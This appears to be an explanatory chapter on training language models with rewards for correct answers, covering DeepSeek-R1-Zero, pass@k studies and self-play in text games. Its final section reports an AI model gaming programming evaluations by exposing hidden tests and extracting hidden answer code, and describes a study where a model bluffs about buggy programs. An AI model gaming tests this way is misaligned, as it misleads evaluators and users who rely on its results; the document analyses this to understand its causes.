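There is little doubt that AlphaZero's network acquired its abilities. If a strong player makes 40 moves in a game, with 35 legal moves available each time, a player moving at random would make the same 40 moves about once in 10⁶² attempts.

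A base model has already seen many worked solutions. If it solves more problems after training, it may have learned a new method, or it may just be using a familiar one more often.

Pretraining also makes such a sparse reward usable. A random game of chess or Go still produces a result to learn from. But a language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer only once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this makes it nearly impossible to start from scratch.

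### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and used no human-written solutions in this stage. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked the final answers to maths problems and ran tests on code. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned, though DeepSeek prompted it to reason before answering.

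R1-Zero had no value function. For each question, it produced 16 answers, and the training procedure compared their rewards. The advantage of answer i was

A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 get the same format reward, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens in mistakes that the model later corrected.

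If all 16 answers are wrong, the accuracy reward gives the model nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one correct answer in only about 1.6% of groups of 16. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Choosing the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often, though longer answers contain more words of every kind.

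No reward was based on length or self-checking, so both pass the reward test for emergence, but they can't be shown to pass the data test. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had seen a lot of step-by-step reasoning, probably including answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. The designers also influenced the timing by doubling the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, when both the score and the length jumped. The word "wait" became common around the same time.

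Longer answers alone do not seem to explain the better scores. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reward length directly in small models that work with images. The answers became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed.

Memorised answers probably don't explain all of the gains either. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after DeepSeek's pretraining data ended in July 2024, while DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model in a more conventional way, scored 43.2%. Memorisation could still have helped on the 2024 AIME, which took place before the data ended, because DeepSeek's filter could miss paraphrased problems.

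### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues tried to separate elicitation from acquisition by letting models try each problem many times. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 80% but lowers the rate on B to zero. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

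| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve B.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

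Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with rewards for correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find a problem's answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of six problems, and the trained model on four of six. They found the same pattern in programming tasks, where guessing rarely works.

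One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training. It was tested on 821 new problems from Omni-MATH, the collection it trained on, and on 500 problems from another set:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
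| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The trained model sometimes beat the base model even when both had many attempts at each problem. After 150 training steps, it solved about five more of the MATH500 problems. Models trained with three of the six algorithms that the researchers compared also did slightly better on Omni-MATH. But these leads are tiny compared with the gains for a single attempt, which supports the view that this training mostly elicited existing abilities.

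A likely reason for the loss of coverage is that the reward does not encourage variety. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that maximising the average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output. Yue and colleagues add that an answer very different from the base model's usual ones is likely to be nonsense. Such an answer receives no reward, so training steers the model back towards familiar answers. AlphaStar had a similar problem with aircraft, but a new line of reasoning is far less likely to work by chance.

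By contrast, a model trained to imitate the answers of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero, did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so size was not what limited the base model.

### Whether longer training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Their run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, which they did not test.

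In their experiment, more training lowered pass@256. But the training set had only 2,000 problems, and at 128 problems per step the model went through each one about 29 times, compared with 1.6 times for R1-Zero and its training questions. This repetition may explain part of the decline, especially as the model's single-attempt score reached 42.5% on the training problems and only 28.3% on new ones. A long run with a large supply of new problems would be a fairer test.

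*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that rewards for correct answers only amplify what a model learned in pretraining. The other reports substantial gains in pass@k on artificial tasks such as Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Researchers can design such tasks to separate basic skills from the ability to combine them.

Both camps may be partly right, because improving old skills can make a new combination of them possible. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is only about 0.26%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 59% of single attempts. The model could already do each step some of the time, but anyone measuring pass@256 on the whole problem would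 conclude that it had gained a new ability.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position from Yue and colleagues for training that follows a curriculum. A curriculum could help by making the first rewards easier to earn, as it did for the Generals.io agent.

### Self-play in text games

Self-play removes the need for a collection of problems with known answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. As in AlphaZero, the reward depended only on the result of each game.

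After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of problems, six of them in mathematics. They also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores were:

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
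| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

It is surprising that models improve at mathematics by playing these games, particularly since Kuhn Poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's average to 43.4%. Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach general methods, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. They used another language model to look for these methods in the written reasoning. In reasoning from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of game records and 71% of maths solutions, but it found expected-value calculations in 78% of game records and only 28% of maths solutions.

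The results also fit elicitation. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points, while the two that had already been trained further gained only 2 and 1.4 points. If the games mainly taught models to reason carefully before answering, models that already did so would have less to gain.

The game results suggest the same conclusion. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest Qwen base model won an average of 18.7% of its games across six games, and the version trained by self-play won 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model without this self-play training won 57.6%. In tic-tac-toe, the base model won 17.5% of its games, less than the 24.5% won by a player choosing moves at random, so it probably had to learn to give legal moves in the required form.

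Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against random opponents. Training against two fixed language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off. The learner's win rate against the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, whereas in self-play its win rate stayed near 50% against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

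Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as exploitation of a fixed opponent, but an agent that was simply getting better at the games would also win more often. The variance of a win-or-loss result is 0.234 at a win rate of 62.5%, only slightly below the 0.25 at 50%, so by this measure Gemini was still a useful opponent. It was much less useful at the start, when the learner never won.

In self-play, one role in a game may be easier to win than the other, which makes the training signal noisy. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game, and subtracted it from the result to calculate the advantage used in training. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning problems fell from 44% to 40%. The reward for winning was the same in both cases, so it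 was not enough on its own to preserve reasoning.

### Cooperative games and games without rules

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative card game, a small version of Hanabi, to tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. They used Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length. Their reward was neither sparse nor based only on outcomes. The model also received 0.05 for each move in a valid format and −10 for an invalid one, which ended the game. Another term favoured short answers and could change the reward by up to 0.5 per turn. Over five turns of tic-tac-toe, this could add up to 2.5, more than the 2 for a win.

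The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game it had not trained on, and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi. Transfer to other problems was less clear. When the model worked alone, its average on seven sets of maths and general questions rose from 60.7% to 62.8%, but its score on difficult science questions fell from 39.4% to 34.9%.

Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in systems in which several copies of a model debate or work together. For these systems, they report gains of up to 10 percentage points on the AIME and an average gain of 3.5 points across all the tests. The AIME has 30 problems, so 10 points is a difference of three problems, and the average is a better measure of the improvement.

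In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned instruction following into a competitive game that a model plays against itself. They report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved more this way than with training methods that used additional data. "Data-free" describes only this stage, since the model had already been trained on a great deal of text and taught to follow instructions. Unlike tic-tac-toe, instruction following has no rules that decide who has won, so the reward depends on some method of judging the answers, and the model may find weaknesses in that method.

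When DeepSeek used a second neural network to score how helpful answers were, the model's reward rose as training continued, but its performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek had avoided using neural networks to score R1-Zero's reasoning because of this risk.

### Cheating on programming tasks

A program that checks answers by fixed rules can also have weaknesses. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some tasks, the model submitted code designed to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

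METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. Exploiting a bug is an exploit in the same sense as box surfing in hide-and-seek, but using a forbidden strategy may only break an instruction.

METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not mean that the model works for that long. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

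| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest figure is far outside the range of METR's tasks, and excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

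Rewards for passing tests are a plausible cause of the cheating. If a reward depends only on whether code passes, a solution that reads the expected answer gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, and training reinforces both. But METR tested the finished model and did not compare ways of training it. The model could also have learned about such tricks from text, or found more of them because it was more capable. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect cheating rates.

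To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the reward and keep the rest of the training the same. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which a model judges whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to give an input that makes the program fail. If it answers "correct", the reward depends on a set of tests, so the model can bluff by calling a faulty program correct and still earn reward when the tests miss the fault.

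The researchers compared two rewards that had the same expected value at the start of training but could lead to opposite results. One of them was given for an example of a failure only if a checker confirmed it. A similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol would train copies from the same base model, using rewards that differed only in whether they rewarded cheating.
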